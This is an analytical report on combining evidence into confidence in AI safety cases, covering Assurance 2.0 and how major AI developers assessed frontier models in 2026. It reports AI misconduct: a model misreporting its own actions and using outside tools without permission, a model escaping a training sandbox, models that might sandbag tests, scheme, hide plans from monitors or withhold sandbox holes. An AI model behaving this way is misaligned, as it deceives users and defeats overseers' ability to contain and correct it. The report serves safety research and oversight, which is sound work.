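The developer also looks again at the 20 earlier releases and updates it reviewed for its assumptions about the deployment setting. In two of them, it ran a safeguard differently from how it had been tested, and the difference mattered. In one case, an engineer loosened a filter after a customer complained, and nobody repeated the tests. In the other, nobody read the alerts over a long holiday. The developer therefore uses 10% (two out of 20) as the probability that it will not operate the biology model's safeguards as tested.

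With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. The developer now requires a second person to approve any filter change and staffs the alert queue on holidays. These changes might justify a lower figure, but they have not been in place long enough to show that they work, so the developer keeps the 10%.

Like the other figures, the 10% measures a doubt in the safety case, not the probability of an attack. It is the largest of the four doubts, and more red teaming of the filter would not reduce it.

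## How can different kinds of evidence be combined into one level of confidence?

The developer of the biology model now has four estimates of doubt, and whoever decides on the release needs to know the overall level of doubt. That depends on how the claims support the conclusion. In some arguments, every claim must hold. In others, each claim is a separate reason to believe the conclusion, which can still hold if one fails. Suppose a developer is 90% confident in one claim and 80% confident in another, and the two are independent. If the conclusion depends on both, the developer can be 72% confident in it. If either is enough, the developer can be 98% confident.

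### Adding up the running example

The developer's top claim, that the release causes no severe attack in its first year, rests on four claims that must all hold:

| Claim | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The threat model covers every important route to harm | 5% |
| The safeguards have no serious flaw that nobody has found | 4.1% |
| The company operates the safeguards as it tested them | 10% |
| Real use matches the setting the developer assumed | 5% |

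In 1,000 releases with these doubts, the threat model would miss an important route in 50, the safeguards would have an undiscovered flaw in 41, the company would operate them differently in 100, and real use would differ from the assumed setting in 50. If no release has more than one problem, 241 have a problem and 759 have none. If the problems overlap as much as possible, they all fall within the same 100 releases, and 900 have none. Confidence that all four claims hold is therefore between 75.9% and 90%, however the doubts are related. If the doubts are independent, it is 0.95 × 0.959 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 77.9%.

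Safety engineers call the cautious calculation the sum of doubts. In this example, it gives a confidence only two percentage points lower than assuming independence does. The difference grows when the doubts are large. If four independent claims each have 70% confidence, the confidence that all four are true is 24%, but their doubts add up to 120%, so the sum of doubts guarantees no confidence above zero.

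The four doubts are probably not independent. A company in a hurry to launch might both rush its threat model and neglect its alerts. If the size of each doubt stayed the same, this overlap would raise the combined confidence above 77.9%. But someone who discovered such a link would probably also have to increase some of the doubts.

The 77.9%, like the doubts behind it, is about whether the argument's claims are true. It is not the probability of a year without a severe attack. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 100 when at least one claim was false, the overall chance would be 22.1% × 1%, or about 1 in 450. To support that 1 in 100, a developer would need evidence about attackers, such as the estimates in Clymer and colleagues' misuse case.

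The calculation also assumes that there is no fifth way to fail and that nobody steals the model. A 2% chance that the first assumption is wrong would lower the result from 77.9% to 76.3%.

### Where more evidence would help

The developer could hire a better red team. If the new team had a 99% chance of finding an existing flaw, rather than 90%, and still found nothing, the doubt about an undiscovered flaw would fall from 4.1% to 0.43%. Confidence in the whole argument would rise from 77.9% to 80.9%. Halving the doubt about the company's conduct instead, from 10% to 5%, would raise confidence from 77.9% to 82.2%.

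Even a perfect red team could not match that, because removing all doubt about undiscovered flaws would bring the total only to 81.2%. Each percentage point of doubt lowers the total by roughly the same amount wherever it occurs in this argument, and red teaming has only 4.1 points of doubt left to remove. Halving the organisational doubt may take longer, since the developer has to show over several releases that its new procedures work.

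The inputs are also too uncertain to justify a figure as precise as 77.9%. The 95% interval for the organisational doubt ran from about 1% to 32%, and varying that input alone would move the total from 86% to 59%. The interval for a mismatch with the assumed setting, 0.1% to 25%, gives totals from 82% to 61%. Uncertainty about the red team's skill matters less, with totals from 81% to 71%. The developer therefore has most to learn from better evidence about its own operations and its customers.

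### Assurance 2.0

Most safety cases have far more than four claims, and some of their steps may be invalid. Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and assessing such arguments. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) approach confidence from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, challenge by critics, and remaining risks. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment.

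Critics challenge the case by looking for defeaters, the specific reasons for doubt introduced in the first section. To illustrate the three types of defeater, suppose a developer claims that its filter stops dangerous answers because 3,000 test requests produced none.

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself: a customer obtained a dangerous answer last week.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: the grader marked some dangerous answers as harmless, so the count is wrong.
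- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim: the count is right, but every test was a single prompt, and attackers hold long conversations.

Assurance 2.0 treats a claim, and every claim above it in the tree, as unsupported while a defeater against that claim remains open. The developer can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept a small remaining doubt after assessing its risk. Assurance 2.0 adds probabilities last, because a high probability does not make an argument's conclusion follow from its premises.

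Assurance 2.0 also weighs evidence before using it. One way is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)]

In the running example, the red team's failure to find a flaw was ten times as likely with sound safeguards as with flawed ones, so it raised confidence that the safeguards were sound from 70% to 95.9%. The written safety policy from the previous section was only slightly more likely at a careful company than at a careless one. A reviewer who was already 95% confident that a company was careful would be 95.3% confident after reading its policy, so the two final figures are almost the same even though the policy contributed very little.

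### What happened when researchers applied it to frontier AI

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a team at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce applied Assurance 2.0 to the seven-day claim from the cyberattack case. The claim allows one day to detect a new type of attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline.

The team gave these three steps illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. It also assigned probabilities to four side-claims, such as the claim that the steps follow one another without delay. Multiplying all seven probabilities gave a confidence of about 20%, while the sum-of-doubts method gave zero. To reach 95% by either method, every element would need a probability of about 99.3%. In an argument with 100 such elements, each would need about 99.95%.

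Those thresholds are hard to meet because several elements are forecasts about people. One is that executives would take a profitable system offline within a day, and a successful drill is only limited evidence of what they would do under commercial pressure. Another is that monitoring detects every new type of attack within a day. If some doubt about this remains, Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk, but the harm from attacks that nobody has yet imagined is hard to estimate.

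The Arcadia team also tried to make the probabilities less dependent on individual judgement. It used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. In place of human experts, the team used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. For seven of the eight defeaters in the cyberattack template, the panel put the probability that the objection was right between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and get round the fine-tuning used to test it.

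Repeating the procedure ten times gave similar answers, so the estimates are reproducible, but 50 copies of one model have the same training and can make the same mistakes. The team found the panel better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. This result is encouraging for general forecasting but provides little evidence about whether the panel can judge one company's monitoring.

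The team proposes a score for deciding which defeater, or objection, to investigate first. It adds the probability that the objection is right to the confidence the developer would gain by refuting it, then divides the sum by the effort of investigating it. The objection that new attacks can go undetected for weeks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. The objection that the company might ignore its shutdown plan scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85. Adding the two quantities is a weakness, because an objection with a 90% probability and no effect on confidence would score 1.5 at an effort of 0.6 and come first. Multiplying them would avoid this. The team does recommend checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights.

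The result is low partly because of the formulas. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use. Both formulas give very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument and barely reflect the argument's structure. Their new method considers why a claim has several subclaims. If the subclaims address the same concern in different ways, confidence can rise towards the top of the tree. The older formulas still suit some steps, and they seem right for the running example, where each claim rules out a different failure. The seven-day claim has a similar structure, so a better formula would probably still give it low confidence.

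### Two lines of evidence for the same claim

A multi-legged argument supports one claim with two or more separate lines of evidence, or legs. For example, a British defence standard for software suggested one leg based on proof and another based on statistical testing. *Multi-Legged Arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) examines how diversity between the legs affects confidence.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a probability model of the two legs in the defence standard. Both legs support the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when it has to act. The first leg is testing. The system passes all its tests, but this is weak evidence if the method for recognising failures is wrong. The second leg is a proof that the system meets its specification, which may itself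 be wrong.

In one fairly plausible example, adding a second line of argument and evidence (a "leg") cut the doubt to a third, so a doubt of 10% would fall to about 3.3%. If two legs with 10% doubt each were independent, the doubt would fall to 1%, but Littlewood and Wright warn against assuming independence. Both legs can share a mistake, because people who misunderstand what a system should do may write a wrong specification and then use the same misunderstanding to judge the tests.

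They also found that a second leg can lower confidence even when its result is entirely favourable. In an invented example, a developer writes a list of dangerous topics and builds a filter from it. An automated grader uses the list to judge the filter's test results, and a separate program checks that the filter's rules cover every item on the list. This coverage check is easier to pass if the list is too short. Within each row of the table, the test result and the coverage check result are independent.

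| Situation | Probability beforehand | Chance of clean tests | Chance of passing the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| List complete, filter safe | 72% | 100% | 30% |
| List complete, filter unsafe | 18% | 5% | 0% |
| List incomplete, filter safe | 2% | 100% | 90% |
| List incomplete, filter unsafe | 8% | 100% | 90% |

Before seeing any results, the developer is 74% confident that the filter is safe. Clean tests alone raise this to 89%, and passing the check alone raises it to 76%. With both results, however, confidence is 76%, so passing the check after clean tests lowers it by 13 percentage points.

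Passing the check raises the probability that the list is incomplete from 12% to 29%, and a grader that uses an incomplete list will give an unsafe filter clean results. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. A developer can guard against it by having someone else write a second list and grading the tests against that list.

### When the lines of evidence share a blind spot

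Two red teams are less diverse than a proof and a test. Suppose, as a variation on the running example, that half of all possible flaws are invisible to every red team, and that a team finds 90% of the rest. With a 30% probability of a flaw beforehand, one failed search leaves:

0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) + 0.7) = 19.1%

A second failed search lowers this only to 17.8%. If the second team's misses had been independent of the first's, the probability would have fallen to 11.5%. Adding more teams could never bring it below 17.6%, because none of them can see the other half of the flaws.

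A weaker method with a different blind spot would help more than a second red team. Suppose the developer instead examines the model's internal activity with a method that finds half of the flaws invisible to red teams and none of the others. This method finds only 25% of all flaws, compared with 45% for a red team, but if it finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to 11.4%.

Assurance 2.0 has a formula for this effect. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives it as the factor by which a second piece of evidence multiplies confidence in a claim:

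P(second result | claim true and first result) / P(second result | first result)

The factor is large when the second result would be surprising unless the claim were true. After the first team failed, the second already had a 98% chance of failing, so its failure multiplied confidence by only 1.016. The factor for the method that examines internal activity is 1.095.

This kind of dependence could affect the running example more than any of the improvements considered so far. If red teams could not see half of the flaws, the developer's doubt about the safeguards would rise from 4.1% to 19.1%, and its total confidence would drop from 77.9% to 65.7%.

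Different kinds of evidence can share a blind spot too. The developer's threat model determines which requests the testers send, what the red team tries to obtain, which topics the filter blocks and which conversations set off an alert. If the threat model leaves out a route to harm, all four can produce reassuring results. A model that deliberately underperforms can also pass both a capability test and a test for scheming. Before treating two results as independent evidence, a reviewer should look for a single mistake that would make both look reassuring.

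### Two safeguards, one of them possibly perfect

Dependence also matters when a developer relies on two safeguards. If each of two filters misses 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, both miss 1 in a million only if their misses are unrelated. However, a request that is difficult for one filter is often difficult for the other. Suppose 1% of harmful requests are difficult, each filter independently misses a tenth of these, and neither misses any others. Each filter then misses 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, and both miss 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as many as if their misses were unrelated.

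*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a special case in which multiplication is sound. The case grew out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, and might have no design faults.

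Call the complex safeguard A and the simple one B. B is "perfect" if it never fails to prevent the harm, however long it operates. A "demand" is an occasion when the safeguards have to act. Then:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

Both A and B can fail on a demand only if A fails and B is imperfect. A cautious assumption is that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, so once the probability that A fails and the probability that B is imperfect are known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on this demand. The chance that both fail is therefore at most the product of the two probabilities. If A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

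The bound has four conditions:

- Either safeguard must be able to prevent the harm alone.
- "Perfect" must refer to the harm itself. A proof that B meets its specification is good evidence, but the specification may be wrong.
- A's failure rate must come from the demands it will actually face.
- The assessor's uncertainty about A's failure rate must be independent of the uncertainty about whether B is perfect.

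The last condition is difficult to meet, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) also discuss. If A fails unexpectedly in a test, an assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the task, and so trust B less too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a separate probability that a common cause defeats both safeguards. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, the total doubles to about 2 in 100,000. Improving A or B can then at most halve the total, because neither change affects the common cause.

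Another approach, which Littlewood developed with Andrey Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor might be 95% confident that A fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's chance of being imperfect is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that A and B fail together on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands.

For AI, B could be a small program that blocks an agent's network connections, and A could be a monitor of the agent's behaviour. A neural network that filters conversations is unlikely to qualify as B, because red teams have often found ways around such filters. But an attacker, or a scheming model, can search for actions that the monitor misses. A's failure rate on those actions may be close to 100%, which would raise the bound from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, so most of the protection against a capable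 adversary has to come from B.

The average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. Over a million ordinary demands, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means ten failures on average. But without a common cause, there is a 99% chance that B is perfect and nothing goes wrong, and a 1% chance that B is imperfect and up to about 1,000 demands end in failure. A decision-maker worried about a single catastrophe should give more weight to the 1% than to the average.

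### Numbers or structured judgement?

Many safety engineers distrust calculations like these. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively and only one positively. It also cites a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that supporters usually illustrate these methods with examples instead of testing them, and that some methods can give implausible results. They wanted further validation before anyone used the methods to justify deploying a critical system.

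Both numerical and verbal statements of confidence can mislead decision-makers. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Challenger disaster. Engineers had serious concerns about how seals on the space shuttle would behave in the cold, but managers relied instead on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, American decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure.

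Reporting confidence as a number can also penalise developers for being honest. If the developer of the biology model had left the claim about its own conduct out of the safety case, it could have reported 86.5% instead of 77.9%, because the case would have omitted the largest doubt. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the figures by hand to credit more thorough arguments, but these adjustments are subjective and make cases harder to compare. A regulator that set a minimum of, say, 85% would give developers a reason to leave claims out.

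The alternative is structured judgement. In Assurance 2.0, the evaluator writes a "sentencing statement" explaining why the evidence is sufficient, which doubts they explored and what evidence would disprove the claim. This records reasons that a percentage leaves out. But to approve the biology model, the evaluator must still judge that the four doubts are small enough together, and people are poor at adding up doubts in their heads. Four claims that each seem "very likely" can easily leave a one in five chance that at least one is wrong.

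Numbers seem most useful for comparing options and finding the weakest part of an argument. In the running example, the organisational doubt remains the largest unless the other estimates are badly wrong, and the developer can act on this even if the 77.9% total is not accurate to the decimal place. The total is less suited to deciding whether 77.9% is enough for release. The Arcadia team agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby that such totals are better for comparisons than as absolute measures, and reports their advice to use them mainly for less critical systems. Developers of frontier models therefore have the least support for a numerical pass mark when the stakes are highest.

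A decision-maker should see the total with its range, the doubts that contribute most to it and the evaluator's written reasons. For the biology model, the evaluator could report that confidence in the argument is roughly 78%, that it could be below 60%, and that the main doubt is whether the company will keep its safeguards running as tested. An executive who reads this knows to ask about the alert queue before asking for another red team.

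## How do AI developers combine the evidence in 2026?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish arguments about the risks of their frontier models, drawing on several kinds of evidence. They mostly express their confidence in words, so readers have to work out which evidence a conclusion depends on and how much the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

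OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. OpenAI writes that this documentation would ideally be a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

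The guidelines apply only to this kind of training and not to the use of a model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. The developer of the biology model asks what people might do with a finished model, but a safety case for training has to address the danger that the model does damage while the company is still training and testing it. Because there is no finished model to test before a training run ends, the evidence has to come from earlier runs, unfinished versions of the model, and the computer systems that hold it. Feakins and colleagues criticised AI developers for looking for safety evidence too late, and guidelines for training partly answer that criticism.

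The technical part of the guidelines covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training should keep the model from learning bad behaviour. The main concern is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, so staff and AI agents look for badly designed tasks and repair them. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and to set limits that block further progress if exceeded. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model that earns rewards for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its plans.

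Containment should keep the model away from outside systems. Red teams test the containment using unfinished versions of frontier models. Monitoring should catch misaligned actions that happen anyway. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

That automatic pause is useful in a safety case because the developer has to show that software works, which is much easier to test than whether tired employees will respond to alerts. In the running example, nobody read the alerts over a long holiday, and the developer had to include the risk of this happening again in its 10% doubt about its own conduct.

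However, the pause helps only if the monitor raises an alert. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of familiar kinds of misbehaviour and 40% of unfamiliar kinds, and one in five cases is unfamiliar. It then catches 84% of all cases, but a test built from past incidents would give a figure of 95%.

### Dissents, vetoes and investigations

The operational part of the guidelines covers who decides whether a training run goes ahead. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent that includes an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

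Several vetoes are better than one, but they are not independent checks if everyone reads the same document. Suppose a run is unsafe and each of three leaders independently has a 60% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is about 94%. If the document leaves out the problem 30% of the time, and nobody can notice it in those cases, the chance falls to about 66%. A fourth veto would raise this only to about 68%. A dissenter with access to the underlying records could notice problems the document leaves out, which is a good reason to grant that access.

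Under the guidelines, a senior leader is also answerable for each safety case and for the response to incidents, and safety is part of performance reviews. Auditors should have enough access to check whether the case is true. If someone discovers an open defeater, such as a new security hole that could invalidate the case, the company should immediately start its plan for pausing every affected training run.

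The last part covers investigations of misalignment incidents. Researchers should repeat or alter parts of the training to find the cause of the behaviour, and employees should be able to request the original records. OpenAI says that after a severe incident it should publish the findings and its improvements, and inform affected outsiders as soon as possible. Finding the cause matters because the safety case for the next run has to show that the cause is gone, and blocking the particular action that went wrong would not show this.

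Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. He has a point, because a company whose containment stops 99 of every 100 escape attempts will learn about its model's behaviour very slowly if it counts only the one that succeeds. He also worries about OpenAI's reliance on listing risks one by one. He thinks the guidelines, if fully implemented, would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but would still not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

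OpenAI was already putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. Raj reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that by November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case. A central system can stop a job, so staff cannot treat the safety case as paperwork to finish later.

But "safety case" may have become a looser term. In September, OpenAI said it was working towards full safety cases, and seven weeks later it listed them among processes it had already introduced. An "approved safety case" is probably one that passed OpenAI's internal review, and it may fall far short of what a nuclear regulator would accept.

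### Which protections matter at each stage?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, extends the argument from training to release. OpenAI groups its protections into four layers and relies on them to different degrees in each of three stages. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Protections that matter most | Evidence the argument needs |
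|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxed systems with no live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring | Failed escape attempts by capable models; tests of the monitors |
| Internal deployment | Practical work by OpenAI staff | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring | Tests of the model's propensities; records of staff use |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI | Alignment and system-level controls | Tests of propensities; red teaming of safeguards; evidence about users |

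OpenAI uses this order because it cannot yet rely on a model's alignment during training, so it restricts what the model can reach. Employees need a model with wider access to do useful work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* mentions the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, and lists leaks of sensitive data among the dangers.

The order makes sense, but the evidence gets harder to interpret as a model moves through the stages. Engineers can test a sandbox directly by attacking it. Once the company opens the sandbox, the model can do the most damage, and the argument relies most on the model's alignment, or how it tends to behave. Evidence about alignment can be misleading if the model recognises when it is being tested.

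The safety reviews also depend on good behaviour at one stage predicting good behaviour at the next. A model that never contacted an outside service during training may have had no opportunity to do so. OpenAI has seen this kind of inference fail before, when the long-running model behaved in ways its pre-deployment tests had missed. Limited internal use with close monitoring is a sensible way to find such problems, although it exposes the company's own systems to them.

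During the research stage, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. Unlike human red teams, these attackers are about as skilled as the models the sandbox has to contain. But a model that wanted to escape later would have a reason not to report a hole it found. OpenAI could check for this by planting holes and counting how many the models report, although a model might recognise the planted ones.

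The sandbox failed on 20 September, when a model in training used a mistake in the network settings to get limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone cannot contain highly capable models, so it relies on "defense in depth", in which other layers prevent or limit the harm if one fails.

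Like the two filters in the previous section, these layers may fail together, because a model skilled enough to escape may also be good at hiding its intentions. If a sandbox fails in 1 of 100 escape attempts and the monitor misses half of those escapes, 1 attempt in 200 succeeds undetected.

OpenAI says monitoring depends on "monitorability", meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. OpenAI measures monitorability during training and before deployment. A safety case would also need evidence about whether monitorability drops in poorly aligned models, because if it does, alignment and monitoring would fail for the same reason.

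The November post is less definite than the September guidelines about who decides. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI has also arranged for four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

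### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, on the same day as the September guidelines, shows how unfavourable evidence can decide a case. According to the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra in that it was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also had problems with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even if this might be unsafe.

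Both findings are empirical and concern what the model tends to do. They contradict the claim that it behaves as intended, so good results elsewhere could not make up for them.

Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for this bad result than it would have been for a good one. The tests may have exaggerated the misbehaviour, as they did in OpenAI's study of models with high rates of metagaming. But a developer who wanted to release the model anyway would have to show that the tests had exaggerated it, because uncertainty about a test should count against a release whether the result was good or bad.

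The comparison with GPT-6 Astra also made the decision easier, because OpenAI could see that the new model was worse than the old one without settling how much deception is acceptable. A comparison like this can justify stopping a release, but it offers less support for allowing one, because a model that deceives users as often as its predecessor may still do so too often.

Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its own actions is a poor product, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons for the decision.

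OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and to build future GPT-6 models from it. This is reasonable if the new training removes the cause of the deception. But if a company keeps retraining a model until it passes, a flawed model will sometimes pass by chance. If each flawed candidate has a 10% chance of passing, and the company independently tries five, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes. The safety case for the next model should therefore report how many candidates failed first and include tests that the company did not use to choose among them.

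### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 is an early real example of a broad argument about misalignment. It concluded that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

Anthropic was moderately confident that Opus 4 did not have consistent, dangerous goals, which is a claim about propensities. It was also moderately confident that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught, which is partly an inability argument. It then considered what would make particular routes to harm difficult, such as the model doing safety research badly on purpose. This step took account of the setting, including the company's monitoring and security.

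Combining claims in this way can support a low risk estimate even if no single claim is very strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 10% chance that such a model could avoid detection, and a 10% chance that it would then cause serious harm. The overall risk is 0.1%. However, the second and third numbers have to describe a model that already has dangerous goals. Such a model might hide its abilities in tests, so a developer cannot simply take its chance of avoiding detection from an ordinary capability evaluation.

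Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report still depends partly on what the company's models can do in secret. The company is unsure about these covert capabilities and about how often its models recognise tests. The two doubts are related, because a model that recognises a capability test can more easily underperform on it deliberately. A reviewer who treated them as separate, minor reasons for the company to be less confident would probably underestimate their combined effect.

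Anthropic could support a "very low" rating for Claude Opus 5 by comparing it with Claude Fable 5. The rating for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is "low", probably in part because no such comparison was available. A developer cannot use an assessment of a weaker model to show that a stronger one lacks dangerous abilities, and Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as having a clear edge at the high end with Opus 5.5.

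The rise from "very low" to "low" does not necessarily mean that Opus 5.5 behaves worse. In the invented calculation above, suppose a new model does equally well on every test of its behaviour, but its greater skill raises its chance of avoiding detection from 10% to 50%. The overall risk then rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Better test results could even hide part of this increase, if they came from the model recognising the tests. To interpret a change in the rating, a reviewer needs to know which part of the argument got weaker. If the inability claim got weaker, more evidence about propensities and safeguards has to take its place.

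The words are also ambiguous. One reader might take "low" to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance and another a 1 in 20 chance, so both could accept the evidence but disagree about whether to release the model. Anthropic's ratings are easier to use for ranking its own models than for setting a limit on acceptable risk.

### Google DeepMind's requirements

Google DeepMind ties its safety cases to critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without suitable safeguards. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches such a level for misuse, the company develops safeguards and writes a safety case on whether they are adequate. It bases the case on safeguard tests and threat modelling, and takes into account how likely and how serious misuse would be. An internal governance body must accept the case before general release. The September 2025 version of the framework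 extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments.

In principle, this combines most of the kinds of evidence that AISI asked for. The tests of safeguards provide empirical and negative evidence, threat modelling is largely conceptual, and estimates of misuse depend on facts about people outside the company. The decision still depends on what the governance body considers adequate, so two careful groups could reach different decisions from the same evidence.

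The best-known published example is the argument that Gemini models cannot scheme well enough to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind applied it to Gemini 2.5 Pro in research and used a related approach in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. The argument combines capability tests with a conceptual premise about what scheming requires, but includes very little evidence about the setting.

This application is about whether a model stays below a dangerous level. It doesn't show how Google DeepMind would argue that its safeguards are good enough for a model above that level, which is the harder task that the framework describes. The published evidence includes Gemini's scores on particular challenges but little about who would stop a bad deployment. OpenAI's September guidelines, in contrast, name the people with a veto but leave the test results to other documents.

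### Evidence before a capability threshold

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring the whole industry to produce some of this evidence in advance. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes an essay credited to Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company. The essay proposes that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It also proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. These limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows.

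The second proposal, from OpenAI, would put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer would have to stop if evidence were missing, whereas a rule that stops development only after someone finds a danger would let it continue. Shared standards would also keep a cautious company from falling behind less cautious rivals. OpenAI cites its own September pause as a safety decision that put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it made without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

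In the essay, OpenAI also argues against relying on alignment alone, since even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. If that is right, a safety case for such a system could not rest entirely on evidence that it is aligned.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a passage of n tokens the probability P, its perplexity on that passage is:

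perplexity = P^(−1/n)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives each token that actually comes next a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8.

Developers can measure perplexity often during training with little computation. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models each give a passage a probability of 1 in 4,096. If one company's system divides the passage into four tokens and the other's divides it into six, the models have perplexities of 8 and 4, although both predicted the passage equally well. Regulators could correct for this by measuring prediction per character on an agreed text, but that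 text would have to be absent from every company's training data.

Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a more serious problem for a safety threshold based on perplexity, because a company could make a model much better at long, dangerous tasks without crossing it. The other evaluations would have to catch the change. Outsiders also cannot verify the perplexity values that OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

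OpenAI suggests that the criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models, since it has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities increase. The claim that people can still monitor a model is more specific than "the safeguards are sufficient", and researchers can test it by checking whether monitors catch known misbehaviour. They would still need an argument that the result carries over to misbehaviour nobody has seen.

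The essay leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had presented legislative proposals on the pace of frontier development a few hours earlier. Without an enforcer, each developer would judge whether its own safeguards were enough, much as it does now.

The table sorts the main documents by the evidence in their central arguments. For OpenAI's guidelines and Google DeepMind's framework, it shows which evidence each company requires.

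| Developer | Document | Present | Thin | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training guidelines, September 2026 | Empirical and negative evidence about training, containment and monitoring; organisational evidence | Conceptual argument that the list of risks is complete | Mathematical evidence |
| OpenAI | Post on managing risk, November 2026 | Evidence about the setting; description of red teaming | Test results; evidence that the layers fail independently | Mathematical evidence |
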